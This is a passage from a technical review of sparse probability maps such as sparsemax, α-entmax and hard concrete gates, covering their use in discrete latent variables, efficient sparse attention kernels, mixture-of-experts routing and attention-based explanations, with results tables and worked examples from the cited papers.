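A third approach avoids sampling. Correia, Niculae and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity*, use sparsemax to compute each option's probability, then calculate the expected loss exactly by summing over the options. Options with zero probability contribute nothing to the sum, so the model doesn't have to compute their losses.

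In the running example, sparsemax gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), so the expected loss is 0.7L₁ + 0.3L₂. Computing it requires running everything after the choice twice, compared with four times for softmax. The gradient has no sampling noise or bias, and the loss only has to be defined for individual choices, not for blends of them.

The gradient is exact for the sparsemax probabilities, so it shares sparsemax's weakness and gives no information about whether L₃ is lower than L₁. Correia and colleagues found that their models usually began with many nonzero probabilities and dropped options during training, so training can favor a useful option before its probability falls to zero.

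They first tested this on handwritten digits, with labels for only 10 per cent of the training images. The model had to choose one of ten classes, and each class it considered required a run of a decoder network. The second test was a communication game. A "sender" network looked at an image and sent one of 256 symbols, and a "receiver" network used the symbol to pick the image out of 16, so random guessing would succeed 6.25 per cent of the time. The results are averages over ten training runs:

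| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: decoder runs | Game: success | Game: receiver runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a simple baseline | 94.75% | 1 | 33.05% | 1 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 95.46% | 1 | 23.51% | 1 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 86.35% | 1 | 27.42% | 1 |
| Exact sum, softmax | 96.93% | 10 | 93.37% | 256 |
| Exact sum, sparsemax | 96.87% | 1.01 | 93.35% | 3.13 |

Summing over sparsemax's support matched the full sum on both tasks with a small fraction of the computation. On the digits, better versions of REINFORCE came close, reaching up to 96.73 per cent with two decoder runs. In the game, the best sampling method reached only 55.36 per cent, and the two Gumbel methods varied greatly between training runs.

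The advantage disappeared when there were too many options to list. In the third test, the model encoded images of clothing as strings of 32 or 128 bits, and even the shorter strings allow over four billion codes. Correia and colleagues therefore used two shortcuts, applying sparsemax to only the ten highest-scoring codes or using SparseMAP, the version of sparsemax for whole structures. With 128 bits, these needed 3.61 and 3.67 bits per pixel to describe test images, compared with 3.49 for Gumbel-softmax and 3.55 for its straight-through version, where lower is better. The Gumbel-softmax figure is hard to compare with the others because part of its calculation treats continuous samples as discrete. But the straight-through model does use discrete codes, and it also did better than both shortcuts.

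The ten-code shortcut is exact only if sparsemax would have kept fewer than ten codes. This was true for most of training with 32 bits, but with 128 bits the model used all ten throughout. So the method works best when a model can score every option and trying each one takes a lot of computation.

### Part discrete, part continuous

A hard concrete gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 with positive probability, like a discrete variable, but it can also take any value in between, like a continuous one. Farinhas, Aziz and colleagues (2021) call this a mixed variable and develop a theory for it in *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions*.

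We can describe a draw as first picking a face of the space of possible values, then picking a point inside that face. A gate has three faces: the point 0, the point 1 and the interval between them. A simplex over three items has seven: three corners, three edges and the interior. With n items there are 2ⁿ − 1 faces, one for each possible set of nonzero items.

This lets us define the entropy of a mixed variable as the entropy of the face plus the average entropy within the face. For a gate at log α = 0, which is exactly 0 or 1 in about a third of draws, the entropy of the face is about 1.26 bits. Training models that compress data into random codes requires such a formula, because the training objective penalizes the information in the code. Gumbel-softmax models often treat relaxed samples as discrete in that penalty, which makes the objective inconsistent.

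Farinhas and colleagues also extended the hard concrete gate to more than two items. They draw a Gumbel-softmax sample, multiply it by a constant of at least 1 and apply sparsemax. With the earlier sample (0.340, 0.507, 0.069, 0.084) and a constant of 2, the result is (0.333, 0.667, 0, 0). They also proposed Gaussian-sparsemax, which adds Gaussian noise to the scores and applies sparsemax directly. For a single gate, this gives the same kind of clipped Gaussian as in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates*.

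They tested single gates as the 128 bits of a code for images of clothing:

| Type of bit | Bits per pixel | Share of code exactly 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary concrete | 3.60 | 0% |
| Gumbel-softmax | 3.49 | 0% |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 3.57 | 100% |
| Hard concrete | 3.57 | 46% |
| Gaussian-sparsemax | 3.49 | 74% |

The first two rows use the same kind of sample but calculate the penalty differently in training, so part of Gumbel-softmax's lead may come from its inconsistent objective. Gaussian-sparsemax matched Gumbel-softmax with a consistent objective and most of its values at 0 or 1. Gaussian-sparsemax's advantage over hard concrete shrinks to 3.53 against 3.57 when both estimate their entropy from samples, which suggests half of the gap comes from having an exact formula for the entropy.

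In a version of the communication game, Gaussian-sparsemax also had the highest success rate of the four sampling methods Farinhas and colleagues compared, and its messages became very sparse. But a message such as "0.3 of one symbol and 0.7 of another" can carry more information than a single symbol, so the comparison with straight-through training is not quite even.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes the most common use of each method. For softmax and sparsemax, that is a weighted average, as in attention.

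| | Softmax | Sparsemax and α-entmax (α > 1) | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through | Hard concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros in training | No | Yes, for low enough scores | No | Yes, in the forward pass | Yes, in some draws |
| Exact zeros at test | No | Yes, for low enough scores | Only after a switch to hard choices | Yes | Yes, for gates that the final rule closes |
| Random | No | No | Yes | Usually | In training |
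| Gradient for the discrete objective | Biased, but exact if the model sums over all options | Biased, but exact if the model sums over the support | Biased, less so at low temperatures | Biased | Biased for on-off gates |
| Choices compete for a fixed total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for one-of-n choices, no for separate gates | No |
| What sets the sparsity | Nothing | α or the scale of the scores | The final hard choice | The number of items picked, or a penalty | The L0 penalty or a target density |

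Softmax is the sensible default for weighted averages that don't need exact zeros. Sparsemax and α-entmax suit attention in which only some words should count, and choices among options that each take a lot of computation to evaluate. Gumbel-softmax suits models that make random choices by design, provided that the network can work with mixtures of options during training and someone checks its performance after it switches to hard choices.

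Straight-through training is the natural option when a blend makes no sense or the number of selected items must be exact. It can also set that number through a penalty. Dai and Goebel penalize the squared difference between the number of selected features and a target, which was 10 per cent of words for most of their film-review models and 15 per cent of patches for images. REINFORCE is useful when the loss has no derivative, for example when the only feedback is whether an answer was right.

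Hard concrete gates are best for permanently choosing which of many weights or components to keep when the number to keep isn't fixed in advance. They suffer less from the mismatch between training and inference that affects Gumbel-softmax, because a trained gate can stay between 0 and 1 unless someone rounds it.

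## Do the zeros survive training and hold up in large models?

Most of the results so far come from small models. In larger models, finding the zeros could take more time than skipping them saves, or training could shift the scores until few zeros are left. Recent work on language models with up to about a billion parameters is relevant to both problems.

### Why zeros are hard to exploit on a GPU

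Attention compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with the others. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the full table of scores has about a billion entries per head, which would fill 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. A graphics processor (GPU) has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one on the chip. FlashAttention, a widely used program for softmax attention, never stores the full table. It loads the queries, keys and values in blocks, computes one block of scores on the chip, and adds the results to running totals. One pass over the scores is enough because the denominator of softmax is a plain sum.

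The threshold τ of α-entmax depends on all the scores, and checking each guess at τ takes another pass over them. The full table of scores is too big to store, so the GPU has to recompute them from the queries and keys on every pass. A zero therefore can't save the work of computing its own score, only the later work of adding up the values and computing the gradients.

A fixed pattern, such as "look only at the last 500 tokens", avoids this because the tokens to skip are known in advance. But it can't adapt to the text's content.

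GPUs also work on blocks, often of 64 by 64 scores, and can skip a block only if all 4,096 of its weights are zero. If 99.9 per cent of the weights were zero but scattered at random, fewer than 2 per cent of the blocks could be skipped. The speed therefore depends on how the zeros cluster as well as how many there are.

### Finding the threshold in a few passes

*ADASPLASH* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) reduced the number of passes by using Halley's method, which uses the slope and curvature of a function to estimate where it crosses zero. Here the function is the sum of the weights minus 1. If the estimate falls outside the interval known to contain τ, the algorithm takes a bisection step instead.

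In the running example with α = 1.5, τ is about −0.18072 and the first midpoint is −0.15. One Halley step from there gives −0.18070, while the next bisection midpoint would be −0.275. In a test with random scores, the combined method reached machine precision in 3 steps, while bisection alone took 23.

AdaSplash also records which blocks contain any nonzero weight and skips the rest when it computes the output and the gradients. Its forward pass is still always slower than FlashAttention's because it loads the keys at least two extra times, so any gain has to come from the skipped blocks.

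Gonçalves and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), one with softmax attention and one with α-entmax attention (α = 1.5), on 10 billion tokens with a context of 1,024 tokens. A training step took 0.98 seconds with softmax and 1.03 with α-entmax. Older implementations of α-entmax took 3.61 and 7.78 seconds. The sparse model had a slightly lower validation loss (3.263 against 3.283). After training, most of its attention weights were exactly zero in every layer except the first.

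They also converted existing text-encoding models to sparse attention, raising α gradually from 1 during further training. For ModernBERT, which reads up to 8,192 tokens, α = 1.5 improved document retrieval on all four test collections. For the older RoBERTa, which reads up to 512 tokens, it improved retrieval on two collections and worsened it on the other two.

AdaSplash was faster than FlashAttention only on artificial inputs that the authors had made very sparse. Its successor, which Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) describe in *ADASPLASH-2*, starts from a better guess at τ. It works in four steps:

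1. The first pass over the keys finds the highest score for each query. The program then shifts the scaled scores so that the highest is 1, which puts τ between 0 and 1.
2. The second pass sorts the scores between 0 and 1 into eight equal bins and counts them. All eight counts fit in a single 64-bit number, so they can stay on the chip. The program treats each score as if it were at the lower edge of its bin and solves this smaller problem for τ.
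3. The third pass refines τ, usually with a single step, and marks the blocks that contain nonzero weights.
4. The last pass computes the output from the marked blocks alone.

Rounding every score down can only lower the estimated threshold, and by less than one bin width, so the first estimate never excludes an item that belongs in the support. In the running example, the shifted scores are (1, 0.8, 0.45, 0.15) and the true threshold is 0.2193. The first estimate from the bins is 0.130, and one Halley step raises it to 0.2199.

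On an A6000 GPU, AdaSplash-2 was at least as fast as FlashAttention-2 once more than about 60 per cent of blocks were empty, and over twice as fast at the highest sparsity. In another test, which used sparsity levels from a trained one-billion-parameter model, the gains grew with context length. However, those levels came from one layer chosen for its high sparsity, so the test doesn't show how much faster the whole model would train. Half of that model's heads were still fairly dense at 4,096 tokens, though they became sparser as the text grew longer.

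### Accuracy against softmax

Gonçalves and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each, and extended some of the larger ones to a context of 32,768 tokens. The results depended on how the models encoded word order. RoPE, a common method, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the scores rise and fall with distance. With α-entmax, the tokens that get nonzero weight can then fall into scattered groups. NAPE instead gives half of the heads no position information, and in the other half it lowers the scores by a penalty that grows with distance. With α-entmax, this penalty makes every weight beyond a certain distance zero.

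The table gives average scores for the extended models, where higher is better. RULER is a set of 13 artificial tasks, such as finding a hidden sentence in a long text, and the in-context learning tasks test how well a model learns from examples in its input:

| | Short texts | RULER, 4,096 tokens | RULER, 32,768 tokens | In-context learning, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, RoPE | 49.5 | 51.4 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
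| α = 1.5, RoPE | 49.7 | 49.3 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| Softmax, NAPE | 49.9 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| α = 1.5, NAPE | 50.2 | 54.7 | 39.4 | 62.2 |

Sparse attention made almost no difference on short texts. On RULER, it helped with NAPE and hurt with RoPE. Even with NAPE, its lead at 32,768 tokens came from two tasks. Sparse attention scored 45.8 against softmax's 3.3 at finding the most frequent words, and 27.4 against 7.7 at following a chain of variable assignments. Without those two tasks, softmax would lead by 42.5 to 39.9. The advantage in learning from examples is larger and appears in all five of those tasks.

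Replacing softmax in a trained model does not work without more training. When Gonçalves and colleagues made this change in a one-billion-parameter model, its average score on short-text tasks fell from 53.0 to 42.2. It returned to 53.0 after training on 2 billion more tokens, 4 per cent of the original training tokens. This could matter to anyone who wants sparse attention for interpretability but can't afford to train a model from scratch.

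### Skipping the cache during generation

When generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all previous tokens in a cache. For long texts, reading this cache can take over half the time per token. AdaSplash doesn't reduce this reading time, because it reads every key to determine which weights are zero. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) tries to predict where the nonzero weights are before reading all the keys.

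Their method divides the cache into pages and keeps a short summary of each page's keys, including the mean and spread of every coordinate. For a new query, it uses these summaries to approximate the mean and spread of the scores on each page. It then assumes the scores are normally distributed and finds the threshold τ at which the expected weights over all pages add up to 1. Finally, it estimates the highest score on each page and loads only the pages where that estimate is above τ, with an optional safety margin.

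Suppose the skipped tokens would have had a total weight of δ. The full output is then (1 − δ) times the average over the loaded tokens plus δ times the average over the skipped ones, so skipping them changes the output by

δ × (average of loaded values − average of skipped values).

With softmax, δ is never zero. Cutting off the last item in the first section's example changed the average by 0.084 × 9, or about 0.75. With α-entmax, δ is exactly zero if the loaded pages contain the whole support. The normal approximation does not guarantee that they do, since a page with one unusually high score can look unimportant.

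Duarte and colleagues tested the method on the billion-parameter NAPE models from the AdaSplash-2 experiments. With a million tokens in the cache, attention took 3.6 milliseconds, 2.88 times faster than full softmax attention and 5.5 times faster than full α-entmax. However, accuracy did not hold up to that length. When the task was to find a password hidden in a text, the sparse models began to fail at around 200,000 tokens, while softmax models that read only the highest-scoring pages failed at 12,000 to 20,000.

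On RULER at 32,768 tokens, the new method scored 41.2, against 38.5 for the same model with its full cache. The softmax model fell from 34.7 with its full cache to 8.8 when it read only 1,024 tokens. So skipping tokens works much better with the sparse model. The smaller differences are less certain, because the AdaSplash-2 paper reports 36.8 for what should be the same softmax model with a full cache.

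### Does attention spread out as the text gets longer?

In the first section, a word that scored 5 points above 1,000 others received a softmax weight of 0.13. Its weight falls to 0.015 with 10,000 others and to 0.0015 with 100,000. If the scores stay within a fixed range, every softmax weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows, and the distribution approaches uniform. With α = 1.5, a word that leads by at least 2 points takes all the weight, however many other words there are.

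Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. They prove that adding a token always lowers the softmax weights of all the others, whereas α-entmax leaves the weights unchanged if the new token's score is low enough. Adding a fifth item with a score of −1 to the running example lowers the first softmax weight from 0.457 to 0.435, but sparsemax still gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, 0).

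They measure spread by dividing the entropy of the weights by log n, its maximum for n tokens. For softmax with bounded scores, this ratio approaches 1 as n grows. For α-entmax, it stays at or below β if the support grows no faster than n^β, with β < 1. The proof assumes this slow growth, but training doesn't guarantee it. For example, if a thousand tokens all have the same score, α-entmax gives them equal, nonzero weights.

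α-entmax can also become too selective. In a longer text, the highest score is likely to be further above the rest by chance alone, so a fixed α may drop tokens that the model needs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by

δ + β(log n)^γ,

where δ is a constant (unrelated to the δ above), and each head computes β and γ for every token. A negative γ makes the factor fall as the text grows, which keeps more tokens in the support.

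They first trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on longer ones. In the recall task, the model had to find the value stored with a given key, and in the reversal task it had to output a sequence backwards. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on contexts of 2,048 tokens and tested them at eight times that length. Lower is better for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The other columns show percentages correct:

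| | Recall, 64× training length | Recall, 1,024× | Reversal, 2× | Hidden sentence, 8× | Perplexity on scientific papers, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 12.71 |
| Softmax, scores scaled by log n | 98.3 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 12.31 |
| α = 1.5 | 92.7 | 9.3 | 86.0 | 1.2 | 10.07 |
| α = 1.5, learned scaling | 99.6 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.01 |

Zeros alone were not enough. Plain α-entmax was worse than softmax at recall up to 256 times the training length, and at eight times the length it almost never found the hidden sentence, although its perplexity was nearly the best. Scaling alone helped softmax to find the sentence but did nothing for reversal. The combination had the best score in every column, but it has limits too. It failed completely at sorting sequences eight times longer than those in training, as every other method did. (The paper also tested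 copying, but its figures for plain α-entmax are identical to those for reversal, which looks like a mistake in the table.)

### When the network learns to avoid the zeros

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Routers usually apply softmax to their scores and keep the top two experts, so every token uses exactly two. A sparse map could let the number vary. If one expert scores far enough above the rest, the second gets a weight of zero and only the first contributes.

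Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, tested whether this happens after training. They trained models with 1 billion parameters, 302 million of them active for each token, on 10 billion tokens. Four layers had 27 experts each. The models differed only in the probability map. One of the maps was normmax, which gives exact zeros but makes the nonzero weights more equal than α-entmax does.

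| | Softmax | α = 1.5 | Sparsemax | Normmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at which the second expert drops out | infinite | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Experts contributing per token | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.931 | 1.787 |
| Tokens with a single expert | 0% | 0.05% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Weight on experts outside the top two | 66% | 46% | 15% | 25% |
| Validation loss | 3.232 | 3.240 | 3.242 | 3.244 |

With α = 1.5, the zeros among the chosen experts almost disappeared. All three sparse maps dropped experts early in training, but this router then went back to using both. With α = 1.5, the second expert drops out when the top expert's score leads by at least 2 points. The softmax model had leads that large in 7.8 per cent of cases. The router with α = 1.5 rarely did, because it learned scores with less than half the spread, and 99 per cent of its leads were below 1.45.

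Sparsemax and normmax drop the second expert at the same lead, so on identical scores they would always use a single expert for the same tokens. In the trained models, normmax used a single expert three times as often as sparsemax because its router learned larger leads. Normmax sent 54 per cent of tokens to a single expert in the first of the four expert layers and 7 per cent in the last.

Correia and colleagues had already warned that a network can offset α by rescaling its scores, and these results show how strong that effect can be. A map that can output zeros may hardly ever do so after training, so anyone who relies on the zeros should count them in the trained model. Brogueira and colleagues don't identify why the scores end up close together, and they trained each model only once, so the small differences in loss are weak evidence of which map is best.

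The zeros further down the ranking did survive, and they were useful. When the finished models were allowed to use up to eight experts without retraining, the loss rose by 0.58 with softmax, 0.25 with α = 1.5, 0.06 with normmax and 0.02 with sparsemax. The softmax model had to mix in six experts that it had never learned to combine. Sparsemax gave many of the extra experts a weight of zero and used 4.3 experts on average. This could save computing time if the software skips experts with zero weight, but this was not measured.

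None of the models in these five papers is much larger than a billion parameters, so the papers don't show how sparse attention and routing behave at the size of the leading language models. The papers are also not independent of one another, since Marcos Treviso is an author of all five.

### Random gates on larger tasks

Hard concrete gates at first performed poorly outside small benchmarks. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) compared them with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights during training. They tested a transformer on English-to-German translation and ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the large ImageNet collection. Magnitude pruning matched or beat the more complex methods, and the researchers could not get a ResNet-50 with hard concrete gates to be both sparse and accurate.

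Tuning may explain part of this. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the gates worked only with a much higher learning rate. The 2019 comparison put gates on individual weights, so it doesn't rule out success with gates on larger parts of a network.

Another problem with random gates is that the network trains with noise and then runs with fixed gates, whereas sparsemax and α-entmax work the same way in training and in use. Choosing the fixed values well does not fully solve this. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, z₁ − z₂), where each gate is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. In training, the output is 1 in a quarter of draws and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. If both gates are then fixed at their average of 0.5, the output is always 0. In a deep network, later layers receive such changes from many neurons at once.

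The gap shrinks as training pushes each gate towards always open or always closed, because the noise then has little effect. *L0onie* eliminates the gap by removing the noise from training, so that training adjusts the same network that people use.

Without noise, a gate closed by mistake may never reopen. The smooth formula for the probability that a random gate is nonzero can still serve as the penalty, but it no longer gives the expected number of open gates.

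## Does sparse attention show which inputs mattered?

A word that sparse attention gives a weight of zero may still affect the prediction, because the vectors that attention weighs may already mix information from several words. Martins and Astudillo encouraged the natural conclusion that the model ignored such words when they described the few words that sparsemax kept as a "compact and more interpretable selection". *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats the words with nonzero weight as the explanation of a prediction.

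### How a word with zero attention can matter

Take a text of two words with vectors x₁ and x₂. Before attention, an earlier layer mixes them:

h₁ = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ and h₂ = x₂.

If the attention weights are (1, 0), the output is h₁, which is 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂. The second word has more than twice the effect of the first, so its attention weight of zero is misleading. The zero shows only that the output doesn't use h₂.

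Softmax also ranks the two words in the wrong order, since its weights of (0.6, 0.4) give 0.18x₁ + 0.82x₂. However, a reader is more likely to dismiss a word with a weight of 0 than one with a weight of 0.4.

Without the mixing, h₁ would equal x₁ and h₂ would equal x₂, so if the second word had zero weight, deleting it would change nothing. This is because sparsemax gives the other items the same weights when an item outside the support is removed. Replacing the word with a different one could still matter, since the new word might get a high score. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) studied a case closer to this, with attention over patches of an image. It reported test accuracy of about 95 per cent for every method, but sparsemax raised an interpretability score, about 80 per cent with softmax, by more than 10 per cent.

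In a transformer, earlier attention layers mix information between positions, and a reader can try to trace this mixing through their weights. Suppose the first layer's weights are (0.3, 0.7) for the first position and (0, 1) for the second. Combining them with the later weights (1, 0) gives (0.3, 0.7), which is the correct answer here. Attention rollout, an explanation method, combines the weights of all layers this way. A word whose combined weight is zero is more likely to have been ignored than one with zero weight in the later layer alone, but it may still have influenced how much attention other words received.

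### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether softmax attention shows which inputs mattered before anyone tested sparse attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of each word's importance, and that different sets of weights could serve a prediction equally well. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that a weak correlation does not rule attention out as an explanation, because the other measures are not ground truth either.

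Meister and colleagues repeated two experiments from this dispute on the IMDb film reviews. They first pushed a trained network's attention far from its original weights while keeping the other parameters fixed, and accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent. They then trained a new network whose attention differed from the original by just as much, and accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. They suggest that the new network moved information to different positions. In the two-word example, a network could store 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ at the second position and use the weights (0, 1). The output would be the same, but the zero would fall on the other word.

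### Comparing attention with other measures

Meister and colleagues ran their main experiments on three two-class datasets: IMDb film reviews, the shorter film-review sentences of SST, and 20News, where the task is to identify a text's topic. They trained a small two-layer transformer and an LSTM, a recurrent network that read each text in both directions. For attention, they used softmax, sparsemax and sparsegen, which gives sparser attention as its parameter λ increases.

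They measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient measure is the size of the output's derivative with respect to the word's vector, and the erasure measure is the change in the prediction after removing the word. Each measure is divided by its total over all words, so its values sum to 1. In the two-word example, if the prediction is a linear function of the attention output, the gradient measure gives (0.3, 0.7).

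The first result concerns the mixing itself. For each internal vector, they calculated how much each word influenced it and took the entropy of those influences as a share of its maximum, which is 1 when all words have equal influence:

| | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
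| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

These values show a lot of mixing. An entropy of 0.72 in a 280-word review is what 58 words with equal influence would produce. Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparse attention may encourage more mixing, but this table is weak evidence of the opposite, since entropy is lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons.

They then compared the attention weights with the importance of the words. The measure is Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Each cell gives the value for softmax followed by the value for sparsemax:

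| | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| LSTM, erasure | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Transformer, erasure | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

The correlation fell in seven cases and rose in five, and its average barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.34. Sparsemax attention was therefore about as poor a guide to the important words as softmax attention, but it was a much better guide to the important internal vectors. With the LSTM, the correlations for internal vectors rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.97–0.99, as expected, since a vector with zero weight cannot affect the weighted average.

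Meister and colleagues put more emphasis on a third result. On IMDb, they increased λ step by step and found that the correlation between attention and word importance tended to fall as attention became sparser. They take this as a sign that sparsity makes attention less faithful.

Part of this fall may come from how τ-b treats ties. Suppose the importance of the four items in the running example follows the same order as their scores. The softmax weights then have a correlation of 1, but the sparsemax weights (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) reach only 0.91 because the last two items tie at zero. With 13 nonzero weights in a 280-word review, the highest possible value is about 0.30. Treviso and Martins report about that many nonzero weights for their own sparsemax model on IMDb. So the correlation can fall as λ increases even if the nonzero weights always fall on the most important words.

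### A table that contradicts the text

Meister and colleagues also asked whether sparser attention concentrates importance on fewer words. They calculated the entropy of the word importances at different values of λ and correlated it with λ:

| | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

Attention gets sparser as λ increases, so a negative correlation means the entropy falls with sparsity and fewer words hold most of the importance. This would favor sparse attention. Yet the text of the paper by Meister and colleagues says the negative correlation implies that entropy increases with sparsity. The preprint and the published version have the same table and sentence, and the publisher's record shows no correction.

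In principle, sparser attention can either raise or lower the entropy of the word importances. In the two-word example, changing the attention from (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0) raises the entropy from 0.68 to 0.88, and changing it to (0, 1) lowers the entropy to 0. The mistake could be in the sentence or in the signs in the table, and the paper's other results do not show which. A correlation of −0.935 shows that the trend was steady, but the change in entropy could still have been tiny.

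Meister and colleagues also report that the entropy was high in every setting, a finding that does not depend on the disputed sign. Sparse attention did not produce a short list of influential words in these models. There is much less support for their stronger suggestion that sparsity makes attention a worse explanation. The evidence for it is the IMDb trend, which ties may partly explain, and a table that contradicts the text.

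### Can someone recover the decision from the words?

Treviso and Martins tested explanations as a form of communication. A classifier makes a prediction from a text. An explainer then selects some of the words and passes them, without their order, to a "layperson" who has to guess the prediction. The success rate is the share of guesses that match the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

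The classifiers were LSTMs with softmax, α-entmax (α = 1.5) or sparsemax attention, and their accuracies were very similar. The explainer sent either a fixed number of top words or every word with nonzero attention. In the first set of experiments, the layperson was a simple linear model trained on these messages. Four of the datasets were for text classification, and the fifth, SNLI, was for natural language inference. For SNLI, the layperson saw the whole hypothesis but only the selected words from the premise.

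| Success rate of the linear model, % | SST | IMDb | AgNews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, random words | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Softmax, top words by gradient | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Softmax, top words by attention | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |
| Sparsemax, top words by attention | 85.23 | 93.34 | 95.92 | 82.50 | 82.89 |
| Sparsemax, all words with nonzero attention | 85.23 | 93.24 | 95.92 | 83.55 | 82.04 |

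Attention was clearly more informative than gradients or random words. The difference between softmax and sparsemax is harder to judge, because Treviso and Martins warn that success rates can be compared only between explainers of the same classifier. The last two rows share a classifier and are nearly equal. With α = 1.5, sending all the words with nonzero attention was worse than sending a fixed number of top words on four of the five datasets and equal on the other. So the zeros are a convenient way to choose how many words to send, but they did not generally make the message more informative.

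For the second set of experiments, Treviso and Martins replaced the linear model with people. Two annotators guessed the predictions for 200 film reviews and two others for 200 SNLI pairs, so each success rate is based on 400 guesses. They saw the selected words as a shuffled cloud:

| | IMDb: words shown | IMDb: success | SNLI: words shown | SNLI: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, top words by gradient | 5 | 73.50% | 4 | 65.75% |
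| Softmax, top words by attention | 5 | 89.25% | 4 | 72.00% |
| α = 1.5, top words | 5 | 89.25% | 4 | 70.00% |
| α = 1.5, all nonzero | 27.2 | 86.50% | 12.9 | 75.25% |
| Sparsemax, top words | 5 | 89.00% | 4 | 68.25% |
| Sparsemax, all nonzero | 12.8 | 87.75% | 8.0 | 72.25% |

On IMDb, people did slightly worse when they saw all the words with nonzero attention than when they saw only the top five. For sparsemax, the difference was five guesses out of 400. On SNLI, they did better with all the nonzero words, but these messages were two to three times as long as the four-word ones. SNLI premises average 14 words, so with α = 1.5 people saw nearly the whole premise. The improvement probably came from seeing more of the text.

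For one review, the linear model's prediction depended on which words it was given. The reviewer found a detective series bland but praised its "excellent theme song", and all the classifiers predicted a negative review. The linear model predicted positive from the top five words by softmax attention, which were "wished", "excellent", "remembered", "miscast" and "figuring". It predicted negative from the sparsemax message, which also contained "excellent" but included "badly" and "bland".

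### Why the two tests can disagree

Meister and colleagues ask which words changed the classifier's output, while Treviso and Martins ask which words let someone else guess it. These can be different words. Suppose the two words in the earlier example are "great" and "superb". With attention weights of (1, 0), the explainer sends only "great", and any reader will correctly guess that the classifier labelled the review positive, even though "superb" had more influence on that label.

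The tests also differ in which words they count. τ-b compares the order of all the words, including hundreds that matter very little. The communication test uses only the selected words, so it doesn't penalize leaving out an influential word if the selected ones already make its message clear.

The explanations people found most useful on IMDb came from a separate explainer, which Treviso and Martins trained together with the linear model so that the two would learn to communicate well. People who saw its messages, 2.7 words on average, guessed the classifier's prediction 96.75 per cent of the time. But these messages may not be faithful, because an explainer that knows the prediction can choose a word that indicates it, such as "great" or "bad", whether or not the classifier relied on that word.

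Treviso and Martins anticipated this problem. They banned very common words from the messages, trained the explainer to match the classifier's internal representations, and usually hid the prediction from it during training. When they let the explainer see every prediction, the linear model's success rate on IMDb validation data rose to 99.92 per cent, but the explainer's choice of words became much more repetitive. On SNLI, when the explainer had limited access to the predictions, people guessed correctly only 58 per cent of the time, while the linear model succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time. The explainer and the linear model had apparently learned associations that people did not share.

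Treviso and Martins claim that selecting words by sparse attention is more faithful "by construction", because the attention is part of the classifier. This is true of the vectors that attention selects but not of the words, because the model's LSTM mixes information between words before attention is applied, as in the two-word example.

### Recent evidence

Direct tests of whether entmax attention identifies the inputs behind a decision still seem rare in 2025 and 2026, and recent work on images mostly measures other things. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, replaced softmax with α-entmax in the last layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Without retraining the model, they used its patch vectors to label the objects in each image and scored how well the labeled regions overlapped with the true ones,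 from 0 to 100.

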